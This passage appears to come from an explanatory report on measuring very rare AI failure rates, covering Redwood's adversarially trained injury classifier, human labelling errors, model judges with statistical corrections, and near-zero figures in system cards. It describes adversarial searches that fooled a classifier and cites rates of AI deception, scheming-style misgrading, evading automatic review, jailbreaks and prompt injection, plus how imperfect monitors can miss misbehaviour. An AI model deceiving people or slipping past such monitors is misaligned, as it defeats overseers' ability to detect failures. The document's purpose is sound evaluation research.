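The baseline and the last classifier disagreed on two of these snippets, and each was right once. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, they would have to disagree on at least six snippets, with the same classifier right every time. Even a perfect classifier would have beaten the baseline on only two, so this test set could not have demonstrated an improvement.

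A larger shared test could do so, at a price that depends on how many misses the two classifiers have in common. If d is the share of snippets that exactly one of them misses, the number of snippets for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · d/(p₁ − p₂)².

For rates of 0.003% and 0.002%, this gives:

| Share of the better classifier's misses that the baseline also misses | Shared snippets | Cost at 33 cents each |
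|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 million | $1.3 million |
| Half | 2.4 million | $780,000 |
| All | 780,000 | $260,000 |

The counts do not include the prompt weights or the snippets that both classifiers reject. In the actual test, the baseline also missed one of the two snippets that the last classifier missed. This would correspond to the middle row, but two misses are too few to be strong evidence.

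People could label even fewer snippets if they only wanted to compare the classifiers. When both accept a snippet, either both have failed or neither has, so its label cannot change the difference between them. People would only need to label the snippets that one classifier accepts and the other rejects. If the classifiers disagreed about one in ten of the 2.4 million snippets in the middle row, people would label about 240,000, at a cost of roughly $80,000. Those labels would show which classifier fails less often, but not how often either fails.

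Ziegler and colleagues also tried looser thresholds, at which the classifiers miss many more injuries and differences between them are easier to see. They found no meaningful difference there either. This is some evidence that the adversarial examples had little effect on ordinary stories, but they could still have helped at the strict threshold.

### One failure for eight dollars

The team also measured reliability by how long a person needs to find a failure on purpose. Contractors started from an injurious snippet and edited it until the classifier's score fell below the threshold. Their editing tool highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower it. Other contractors then checked that the result still described an injury. The team divided the total working time by the number of successful snippets.

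| | Against the baseline | Against the last classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Thirteen minutes of a contractor's time cost about $8. Finding one of the baseline's failures by random sampling would take about 30,000 labels and $10,000, and when Redwood announced its results, it described the assisted search as about 1,000 times cheaper. A commenter objected that the comparison was unfair, since contractors without the tool would also find failures at a much higher rate than 0.003%. The team agreed, and later ran the direct comparison in the table. At the same hourly cost, a failure found without the tool comes to about $12. Almost all of the saving therefore comes from searching deliberately instead of sampling at random, and the tool contributes a factor of about 1.5. (An informal trial with a single contractor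 had earlier suggested a factor of ten.)

A search time of 13 minutes can't be converted into a failure rate, because the contractors could rewrite both the prompt and the continuation, whether or not the generator would ever have written the result. In 13 minutes they might find a sentence that the generator would produce once in a trillion attempts. Two systems with the same search time could therefore have failure rates a thousandfold apart, and a change in one measure need not appear in the other. In this project, the search time doubled between the baseline and the last classifier, while the number of misses on random snippets stayed at two.

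Search time also depends on who is searching and what they are looking for. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, and most of what they produced was borderline. Ziegler, posting as dmz, described a much worse failure in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]* (dmz, 2022). A colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence that began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

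Even the doubling may overstate the progress. Ziegler suspected that the later classifiers had partly learned to recognise the style of the tool's examples and might be no harder to fool by other means. Search time is still a useful measure for a developer worried about attackers, provided the searchers resemble the attackers.

### The team's later assessment

Redwood judged the project more harshly over the following months. On AXRP, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" compared with the original hope of many nines. The retrospective by dmz was more critical. The team had aimed for a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, and the project "fell well short of that target". Failures still turned up both in random samples and in deliberate searches. Ziegler regretted the positive tone of the blog post summarising the paper, but did not consider the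 project a convincing negative result either, because better training choices might have changed the outcome.

Ziegler thought the team should have retrained the classifier more often while contractors were attacking it. Many contractors had found a simple trick and kept using it, and retraining might have forced them to look for new ones. The classifiers were also small, with about 300 million parameters, and many of their mistakes probably came from poor reading comprehension.

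The retrospective's claim that adversarial training "didn't reduce the random failure rate" goes beyond the evidence. Even if the last classifier had missed nothing, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 0.004%, which is higher than the baseline's estimate, so the test could not have settled the question. The paper's wording, that the rates were not noticeably different, is more accurate.

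Both naive sampling and sampling with unequal but known probabilities can give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. An early version of the paper therefore went too far in calling naive sampling probably the only unbiased method.

The team moved on to simpler tasks that a program can check. Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of an injury, which counted even a hint of a past death. On AXRP, Ziegler said the team should have measured failures by a strict definition and kept the broad one for training, as a safety margin. Of the four missed sentences, the researchers considered only the one about Alex clearly injurious. If only clear cases counted, the baseline would have missed one injury and the last classifier none. A strict definition would make the labels more reliable, but it would also make failures rarer, so people would have to label even more snippets to find them. The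 training labels had included an "Unsure" option, but because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, the test set allowed only yes or no.

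## Errors in the human labels

Some of the yes-or-no labels in Redwood's test set were probably wrong. A few wrong labels in a thousand hardly change the score on an ordinary benchmark, but they can easily outnumber the failures when the failure rate is one in ten thousand.

### More false alarms than failures

A labeller can overlook a real failure or raise a false alarm about an acceptable output. Let s be the sensitivity, the share of true failures that labellers recognise, and f the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable outputs that they wrongly call failures. The apparent rate, meaning the share of all outputs that they report as failures, is on average

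apparent rate = p · s + (1 − p) · f.

Suppose the true failure rate p is 0.0001 and people label 100,000 outputs. If they recognise every failure but wrongly flag 0.1% of the acceptable outputs, they will report about 10 real failures and 100 false alarms, which makes the failure rate look 11 times as high as it is. A model that never failed would also get about 100 reports. With these labellers, failure rates far below the false-positive rate of 0.001 are therefore very hard to tell from zero.

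OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same difficulty in finding messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, which the company estimated at about 0.01% of all messages. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Overlooked failures distort the estimate much less. If the labellers recognise only 90% of failures, they report 9 failures where there are 10. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, found the same asymmetry at Pinterest, where a language model labels the content. They therefore tune the model mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping its sensitivity above a minimum.

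False alarms can also make a perfect model fail the test that allows no failures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, labellers would wrongly flag about 30 of its 29,956 outputs. For the model to have a 95% chance of passing, they could wrongly flag no more than one output in about 584,000.

### Subtracting the false alarms

If the developer knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate:

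p = (apparent rate − f) / (s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives the correct rate, (0.0011 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001), or 0.0001. But because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, a small error in the false-positive rate, f, has a large effect on the result. A developer who believes f is 0.0008 gets 0.0003, three times the correct rate, and one who believes it is 0.0012 gets −0.0001. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimate is negative whenever the apparent rate is below the false-positive rate.

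Even a developer who knows f exactly would get a negative estimate about 16% of the time, because the number of reports varies by chance. Estimating p to within 20% would take about 10.6 million labels, compared with 960,000 from perfect labellers. In practice f is also uncertain, and measuring it to within a fifth of p would require labels on about 9.6 million outputs already known to be acceptable.

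Real calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and checked the model on 164 pairs. The model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%), so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the apparent rate was below 3.2%.

Dobi and colleagues correct their figures only when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. A measured rate of 0.0001 could therefore go uncorrected only if the false-positive rate were below about 0.00001. By the rule of three, confirming that takes about 300,000 acceptable outputs with no false positives. That is ten times the 30,000 labels needed to show a failure rate below 0.0001 when no failures are found.

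Ordinary quality control for labels is much less precise than measuring very low failure rates requires. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate how many labels an expert has to check to estimate the share that are wrong. If 5% are wrong, checking 100 labels gives a margin of about ±4 percentage points, and checking 200 gives ±2.75. They also tried acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that only decides whether a batch is good enough, and it needed up to 50% fewer checks. Even with that reduction, a developer measuring very low failure rates would still have to check a hundred thousand labels or more.

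### Second and third opinions

It is usually cheaper to prevent false alarms than to subtract them. One way is to have two people label every output and a third settle the disagreements, as Redwood did. If each person is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the final label is wrong with probability

3ε² − 2ε³ ≈ 3ε².

For ε = 0.001 this is three in a million, so the 100 false alarms fall to about 0.3. Another method is to get a second label only for the outputs that the first person labels as failures, and to count a failure only if both labels agree. The table compares the two methods for 100,000 outputs with 10 real failures, assuming independent errors, a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%.

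| Procedure | Labels | False alarms | Real failures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per output | 100,000 | 100 | 9 |
| Second label for reported failures only | 100,109 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Two labels per output and a tie-breaker | 200,202 | 0.3 | 9.7 |

Re-checking the reports removes nearly all the false alarms for 109 extra labels. It doesn't catch the failure that the first labeller overlooked, and the second labeller may reject a real failure. A developer who re-checks only the reports therefore corrects only the errors that count against the model. Labelling everything twice recovers most of the overlooked failures but takes twice as many labels.

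*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm, also limited its correction to reports picked out by an initial search, where true cases were about a thousand times as common as in the full collection. According to the paper, a corrected count for the full collection would be meaningless unless specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) were nearly perfect.

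The figure of 3ε² holds only if the labellers' errors are independent. Suppose that one acceptable output in 10,000 is worded so that almost everyone misreads it as a failure. These outputs account for only 10 of the original 100 false alarms, but all 10 remain after the tie-breaker, as many as there are real failures. A majority vote also does little to reduce errors on ambiguous outputs. If each labeller has a 40% chance of flagging an output, a majority of three flags it 35% of the time.

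In Redwood's data, the two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary snippets but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones, according to Ziegler and colleagues. If errors on the ordinary snippets were independent and equally likely on every snippet, each labeller would have been wrong about 0.2% of the time, and about one of the 100,033 labels would still have been wrong after the tie-break. The true number is probably higher, because mistakes cluster on the difficult snippets.

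Even one wrong label could matter, because the baseline classifier's failure rate is based on two misses. An injury that the classifier and both labellers overlooked would have been a third miss, and finding it would have required rereading about 72,700 snippets.

Redwood's labellers had to match the staff's answers on ten snippets. The written rules counted illness and death as injuries but excluded any harm less serious than a bruise or a cut. Shared rules like these prevent many errors, but if a rule is unclear, everyone who follows it may make the same mistake.

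### Failures that everyone overlooks

In a test with no reported failures, overlooked failures are the main danger. Labellers report a failure with probability p · s per output, so a clean result limits p · s to about 3/n, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes

3/(n · s).

At a sensitivity of 80%, a limit of 0.0001 takes about 37,400 clean labels instead of 29,956. At 50% it takes about 59,900.

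People may overlook more failures when failures are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and they have found it among radiologists and airport baggage screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students decided which images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. When 10% of the images did, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes of three, five or seven students raised the miss rate, because a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. When 25% of the images showed cancerous cells, majority votes reduced the misses.

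The participants were students judging difficult images, and people may well find dangerous medical advice or a stabbing easier to spot. But 10% is a thousand times higher than a failure rate of 0.0001. At one minute per output, a labeller looking for failures that rare would work about 167 hours to see one.

Epping and colleagues also tested remedies with 290 users of a medical labelling app. One image in five showed a cancerous cell, and the researchers mixed in images with known answers to give the users feedback. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Another remedy was to ask for probabilities instead of yes or no. When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, groups of nine users answering yes or no missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups giving probabilities missed about 9%, with a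 false-positive rate of about 3%, after the researchers recalibrated the answers using the feedback images.

A 3% false-positive rate would produce 3,000 false alarms in 100,000 outputs. Labels with that error rate would be useless as a final verdict on a rare failure, but they could work as a first pass, since re-checking 3,000 outputs takes much less work than labelling 100,000.

Planted failures can also measure sensitivity. If a developer hides 50 known failures among the outputs and the labellers find all of them, their sensitivity is at least 94% with 95% confidence. This doesn't show that it is 100%, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses a Bayesian prior to avoid treating a perfect score on a small calibration set as certain. At 94% sensitivity, the upper bound on the failure rate from 29,956 clean labels rises from 0.0001 to 0.000106, although combining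 two 95% statements guarantees only 90% confidence. The planted failures have to be as hard to recognise as the real ones, but a developer who has never seen the model fail can only guess what its failures look like.

A result of zero failures means little without some evidence about sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated checker that reported no failures on one set of conversations, and observed that no correction can recover the true rate from an apparent rate of zero. The true rate can't be estimated in that case, but a developer can still put an upper bound on it by showing that sensitivity is above some minimum. If a checker recognises one failure in five, the upper bound is five times the one given by the rule of three.

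### How many people should read each output

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a Google Research post, argues that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. This advice comes from simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which compared two models on subjective tasks such as recognising toxic comments. The simulations kept the total number of labels fixed and varied the number per item.

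The best split between the number of items and the number of raters per item depended on the measure. For accuracy against the majority vote, one or two raters per item worked best on all three datasets about toxicity, safety and offensiveness. For comparing the full spread of opinion, 80 to 140 raters per item worked best.

A failure rate is closer to the first of these, which favours labelling many outputs a few times each. The simulations did not cover rare failures, though. In the model fitted to the toxicity data, about half of the labels were "toxic", whereas at a failure rate of 0.0001 nearly every output is plainly acceptable. Extra labels are most useful on the outputs that somebody has reported. In the example with 109 reports, ten more labels for each would add only about 1% to the cost and would show whether nearly everyone sees a failure or only a few people do.

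Individual labellers also have habits, so labels from the same person are not independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that treating them as independent makes a test's results look more conclusive than they are. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for this raised the number of labels needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500 on several measures.

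At Redwood, 25 people produced more than 95% of the labels. If 25 people shared 100,000 outputs equally, one person who wrongly flagged 2.5% of their share could cause all 100 false alarms in the earlier example. Comparing how often each labeller reports a failure would reveal this quickly.

### When competent people disagree

Some outputs may have no single correct label, although this section has so far assumed that each is either a failure or acceptable. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations, and reported that the experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Some of the disagreements were probably mistakes, but others may reflect different views of what a good response is. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples from toxicity, factual accuracy and threats to physical safety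 in which several ratings are correct, depending on how a person reads the instructions.

The effect of disagreement between judges depends on the ratio of disputed outputs to clear failures. Suppose a million outputs contain 100 that everyone would call failures and 300 that 30% of competent judges would call failures. Even if no judge makes a mistake, the expected number of outputs counted as failures depends on the rule for combining their verdicts.

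| An output counts as a failure if | Failures per million |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person says so | 190 |
| At least two of three people say so | 165 |
| At least one of three people says so | 297 |
| Most of a very large panel say so | 100 |
| At least a tenth of a very large panel say so | 400 |

Each rule gives a well-defined rate if the developer also specifies who counts as competent. But the rates differ by a factor of four, so a figure such as "one in ten thousand" means little without the rule. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) similarly objects to pooling verdicts into a single label, because pooling hides the disagreement and can make a model judge look at least as good as human judges.

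A detailed written policy can settle some disputes. Pinterest treats its policy as the standard and has experts review doubtful cases. Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false positives are mostly borderline content and seldom harmless. They still count these as errors, although they accept that users have a worse experience when such content becomes more common. But a policy can't cover every case. Redwood asked its labellers for "the most natural interpretation of the text", and people can differ about what that is.

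For a safety limit, the cautious choice is to count every disputed output as a failure. This protects against too narrow a definition of failure, but a model with many harmless borderline outputs may then exceed the limit.

The choice of rule can also change which model has the lower failure rate. Suppose a new version of the model in the table has half as many clear failures and twice as many disputed outputs. Its failure rate falls from 100 to 50 per million if the majority of a very large panel decides each verdict, but rises from 190 to 230 if one randomly chosen person does. Readers can see both changes if the developer reports clear failures and disputed outputs separately.

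## Model judges corrected with human labels

A model judge can read a million outputs for a small fraction of what people would charge. Suppose it recognises 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. In the pool of a million outputs with 100 failures, it would flag 90 failures and 9,999 acceptable outputs. Counting every flagged output as a failure would give a failure rate about 100 times the true one.

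In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) warn against estimating how common something is by counting the items that a ready-made classifier scores above a threshold, or by adding up its scores as if they were probabilities. Both methods go wrong because a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80% chance, and because the new items may differ from the classifier's training data. The usual remedy is to have people label a small random sample and use those labels to correct the classifier.

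### Adding the average difference

The best-known correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes how it works for model judges. People and the model judge both score a failure as 1 and an acceptable output as 0.

1. The judge gives a verdict on a large number N of outputs, and the developer takes the average.
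2. People label a random sample of n further outputs from the same distribution, and the judge gives its verdict on these too.
3. For each labelled output, the developer subtracts the judge's verdict from the human label, and averages the differences.
4. The estimate is the sum of the two averages.

If the judge raises too many false alarms, the average difference is negative and lowers the estimate. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's average error is added once and subtracted once.

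In the running example, the judge's average over a million outputs is 0.010089. A typical sample of 10,000 human-labelled outputs contains one failure, which the judge flags, and 100 false alarms. The average difference between the human and judge labels is (1 − 101)/10,000, or −0.0100. Adding this to the judge's average gives an estimate of 0.000089, close to the true rate of 0.0001.

But the number of false alarms in the sample varies by chance, typically by about ten either way. With 110 false alarms the estimate would be −0.0009, and with 90 it would be 0.0011. The human labels alone would give 0.0001 in all three cases. With a sample of 10,000, the estimate of the judge's false-positive rate has a standard error of 0.001, ten times the failure rate the developer wants to know. The correction carries this error into the final estimate.

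The variance formula gives the same answer:

variance = Var(judge)/N + Var(judge − human)/n.

The variance of the corrected estimate has two terms. The first is small with a million judge verdicts. The second depends on how often the judge's verdicts and the human labels differ. They differ on about 1% of outputs, so the second term is about 0.01/n, where n is the number of human labels. An estimate from the human labels alone has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, or about 0.0001/n, where p is the failure rate. The corrected estimate therefore has about 100 times the variance of the estimate from human labels alone.

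The same judge helps a great deal at higher failure rates. The table shows how many human labels alone would match 1,000 human labels combined with unlimited verdicts from this judge. The last column is for an improved version of the method.

| Failure rate | Value of 1,000 labels with the simple correction | Value of 1,000 labels with the tuned correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,700 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 910 | 1,730 |
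| 0.1% | 100 | 1,080 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,008 |

When the failure rate is below about 1.1%, a developer with this judge gets a better estimate by ignoring its verdicts than by using the simple correction.

### Giving the judge less weight

The tuned version, often called PPI++, avoids this by letting the judge count for less. Its estimate is

human average + λ · (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set).

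With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it is the human labels alone. Every λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, so the developer can choose the one with the lowest variance:

λ = Cov(human, judge) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(judge)].

In the example, the best λ is about 0.009. This is roughly the difference between a flagged output's chance of being a failure, about 0.9%, and an unflagged output's, about 0.001%. With this λ, ten extra false alarms in the labelled sample move the estimate by only 0.000009.

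With the best λ, the tuned estimate never has a higher variance than human labels alone. The reduction in variance depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, the method needs only 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as human labeling alone to reach the same variance. For rare failures, ρ² is approximately the judge's sensitivity multiplied by its precision, the share of its flags that are real failures. Here ρ² is about 0.9 × 0.9%, or 0.8%, so 10,000 human labels with unlimited judge verdicts give the same variance as about 10,080 human labels alone.

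A judge with the same sensitivity but fewer false alarms would do better. The last column gives the number of human labels needed to estimate a failure rate of 0.0001 to within 20%. Without a judge, this takes 960,000 labels.

| False-positive rate | Share of flags that are real failures | Labels saved | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 952,000 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 7% | 889,000 |
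| 0.01% | 47% | 43% | 551,000 |
| 0.001% | 90% | 81% | 182,000 |

To save even half of the labels, this judge would need a false-positive rate of about 0.007%, lower than the failure rate itself.

The developer has to estimate the best λ from the labelled sample, which is also difficult when failures are few. About 37% of samples of 10,000 contain no failures, and in those the estimated covariance is zero, so λ is zero too. The method then estimates a failure rate of exactly zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The developer has to fall back on the rule of three, which makes no use of the million verdicts.

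### When a judge can at most halve the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat the tuned correction if it uses only yes-or-no judge verdicts and a random sample of human labels. Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs it evaluates.

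When failures are rare, this limit can apply even if the evaluated model is not new or especially capable, although the paper presents it as a result about the frontier, where a new model may be better than any judge available to assess it. A model with a failure rate of 0.0001 is acceptable 99.99% of the time, so the limit applies to every judge that is wrong on at least one output in 10,000. The judge in the running example is wrong on about one in 100.

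A more accurate judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than a factor of two. A more general version of the theorem covers a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is below 1. The tuned correction can then reduce the labels by a factor of at most 2/ε. A tenfold reduction therefore requires a judge that is wrong on at most 20 outputs in a million, but that accuracy does not guarantee it. The judge in the last row of the table makes 20 mistakes in a million, ten of each kind, and reduces the labels by a factor of 5.3.

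High agreement with people is no evidence that a judge is useful. In the running example, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people on 99.99% of outputs but does not reduce the number of human labels needed. The judge that finds 90% of the failures agrees on only 99%. Dorner and colleagues show more generally that a judge with any level of agreement below 100% can be useless for reducing that number.

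High agreement with people is also weak evidence that a judge ranks models correctly. If a judge agrees with people a fraction r of the time, its estimate of a model's failure rate can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction, and the error can differ between models. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only when two models' failure rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). For failure rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005, agreement would have to be above 99.9975%.

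The paper uses MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to illustrate the problem. The researchers used GPT-4's answers, 84% of which were correct, as the answer key for Claude Sonnet and for several fictitious models that they made by correcting some of Claude's mistakes. The resulting ranking was badly out of order. A model loses a mark when it answers correctly but the key is wrong, so real improvements can look like failures.

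In experiments on actual models, the reduction in required labels was mostly well below the limit. On MMLU, it was less than a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' replies, GPT-4 came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. According to the paper, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50% in earlier studies of language-model judges.

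A judge can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. On MMLU this helped every time, and the saving in labels slightly exceeded a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate. For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the average probability that a well-calibrated judge assigns to the real failures. If ten of the 100 failures in the running example were so blatant that the judge gave each a 90% probability, ρ² would rise from 0.8% to about 10%. To save more than half of the labels, the judge would have to assign the real failures an average probability above 50%.

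There are two ways to avoid the limit. The first is to use a judge that is far more reliable than the model, which is possible on tasks where recognising a failure is much easier than avoiding it. It is hard to say how often this holds for failures that need a human judge, because a model judge that is wrong about one doubtful case in 10,000 outputs is already at the limit. The second is to stop sampling at random and use the judge's flags to choose which outputs people read. In the running example, this can reduce the number of human labels needed about sixfold with the same judge.

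### Assuming something about the judge

The tuned correction treats the judge's error rates as unknown, but a developer may know something about them, for instance from using the same judge on similar tasks. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such knowledge to reduce the variance.

They start from the probability of everything the developer observes. With failure rate p, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, a human-labelled output falls into one of four groups:

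| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | p · s | p · (1 − s) |
| Acceptable | (1 − p) · f | (1 − p) · (1 − f) |

For an output that only the judge has read, the probability that the judge flags it is the sum of the two probabilities in the middle column. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the observations, and a computer searches for the values of p, s and f that maximize it. Without restrictions on these values, this method is practically as precise as the tuned correction in large samples. The constrained version searches only within plausible ranges for s and f.

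In an early version of the paper, the ranges came from outside knowledge. The newer version calculates them from the same human labels that enter the likelihood. Shen and colleagues found that using the labels twice works well in practice, but their theory does not cover it.

The tests used three collections of real text with known labels. In the first, a small model classified internet comments as toxic or not, and in the second, a small model classified tweets as hate speech or not. In both, a larger model judged whether each classification was wrong. In the third, a judge looked for unsafe replies by Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot. On the internet comments and the chatbot replies, the constrained method lowered the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate, by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Since this error is roughly inversely proportional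 to the number of labels, about 10% more labels would give the same 9% reduction. Dividing the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence, and estimating each group separately, lowered the error by up to 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the chatbot replies when labels were scarce.

These gains are useful at ordinary failure rates, but the method did badly in a simulation of rarer failures. With a true failure rate of 1%, a judge with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and 100 human labels, the estimates averaged 1.8%, with a mean squared error of 0.006. Counting the failures among the 100 labelled outputs would give a mean squared error of about 0.0001, about 60 times lower. Since no estimate can be below zero, an error that large means some estimates were many times too high. Shen and colleagues point out that the method's three unknowns are hard to estimate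 separately when the labelled sample contains few failures. At a failure rate of 1%, more than a third of samples of 100 contain none. They did not test failure rates below 1%.

If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the judge's verdicts would be much more useful. In the running example, 10,000 human labels and a million verdicts would be equivalent to about 17,900 human labels. But this gain requires knowing the false-positive rate extremely precisely. With 100 verdicts for every human label and a true false-positive rate of 1%, assuming 0.99% makes the estimated failure rate about 60% too high, and assuming 1.01% makes it nearly 40% too low, a bias that larger samples do not remove.

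A small error in the sensitivity changes the estimated failure rate only p/(1 − p) times as much as an equal error in the false-positive rate. At p = 0.0001, the error in the false-positive rate therefore has about 10,000 times the effect. With 10,000 labels, the newer version's range for the false-positive rate would run from about 0.9% to 1.1%, which is much too wide to measure a failure rate of 0.01%.

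### Reusing a correction on a new model

A developer who releases a new version every few weeks would like to pay for human labels once and then use the judge to measure each new version. This requires an assumption about what stays the same between versions, and Wu and Resnick distinguish two. The first is that the judge's error rates stay the same. The second is that an output with a given verdict is as likely to be a real failure as before. If the failure rate changes, the two assumptions cannot normally both be true.

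Suppose the developer has measured the judge perfectly on the old version of the model in the running example. The table shows what each assumption implies for two possible new versions, in failures per million outputs.

| New version | True failures | Flags | Estimate if error rates are unchanged | Estimate if flags mean the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many failures | 50 | 10,045 | 50 | 100 |
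| Same failures, but the judge's false-positive rate rises to 1.1% | 100 | 11,089 | 1,223 | 109 |

Under the first assumption, a slight change in the new model's style that triggers a few more false alarms looks like a twelvefold rise in failures. Under the second, a real halving of the failure rate does not show up. More generally, Wu and Resnick write that assuming stable error rates exaggerates any change in the classifier's scores, while assuming a stable meaning dampens it. The choice between the assumptions matters less when the classifier is more accurate.

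They applied both approaches to 2022 comments on news topics, using human labels on comments from August 2021 to calibrate a toxicity classifier. They estimated that 12.93% of the comments on YouTube were toxic, 9.39% on Twitter and 7.75% on Reddit. A moderate drift in the classifier's errors changes estimates of this size somewhat, but the same drift can be larger than a failure rate of 0.01%, so a developer measuring such a low rate needs new human labels for each new version of the model.

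### Near-zero rates in system cards

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its safety tests. Many of the failure rates in these reports are close to zero, and often a model judged the outputs.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) collects several examples, including one from OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model. OpenAI ran 100,000 synthetic prompts and used a monitor to check the responses for deception. The monitor flagged 0.17% of them, or about 170. Chance alone leaves the flagging rate uncertain between about 0.15% and 0.20%, but the monitor's errors could matter much more. If it wrongly flagged 0.17% of honest responses, the true rate of deception could be zero. If it flagged no honest responses but only half of the deceptive ones, the true rate would be 0.34%.

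The simple correction would be more useful here than in the running example because the flagging rate is much lower. With 10,000 random human labels, the margin of error would be at most about ±0.08 percentage points if the monitor missed nothing. That would be enough to tell whether most of the flags were real, but not to measure a deception rate of 0.01%. OpenAI's estimate of 4.6 extremist replies per 100,000 in ordinary ChatGPT use calls for the same caution, because it also came from a model judge. A false-positive rate of 0.005% would be enough to produce that figure even if no replies were extremist.

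Some reports find no failures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study of scheming, meaning covert misbehaviour by a model, in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 attempts. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its misgrading rate is about 0.11%. They also cite the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic review of the model's actions. The upper bound from such a result depends on the number of samples and the judge's sensitivity.

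OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several kinds of near-zero failure rates, each expressed as the share of attempts the model refused or resisted. For jailbreaks from a fixed set of prompts, it gives this share with 95% confidence intervals. For prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or document to take control of the model, the share rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The model also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions.

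That last figure corresponds to a failure rate of one in 10,000. Because it is rounded, the observed rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 failures per 10,000 attacks, and the card gives neither the number of attacks nor an interval. The figure also describes a very unusual distribution, because the attacks were built to succeed. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a note to the card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

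The same card also reports a simulation that is closer to ordinary use. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's opening summary gives this ratio but not the number of flags or the share that people confirmed.

Half as many flags means half as many failures only if the false alarms also fell by half. Suppose Sol had received 100 flags, 80 of them false alarms, and Astra had received 50. Sol would have 20 real failures among its flagged tasks, but Astra could have anywhere from 0 to 50. People would have to read the 150 flagged tasks to find out, which is much less work than labelling 54,000 but would not reveal any misbehaviour that the judge had missed.

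## Choosing which outputs people label

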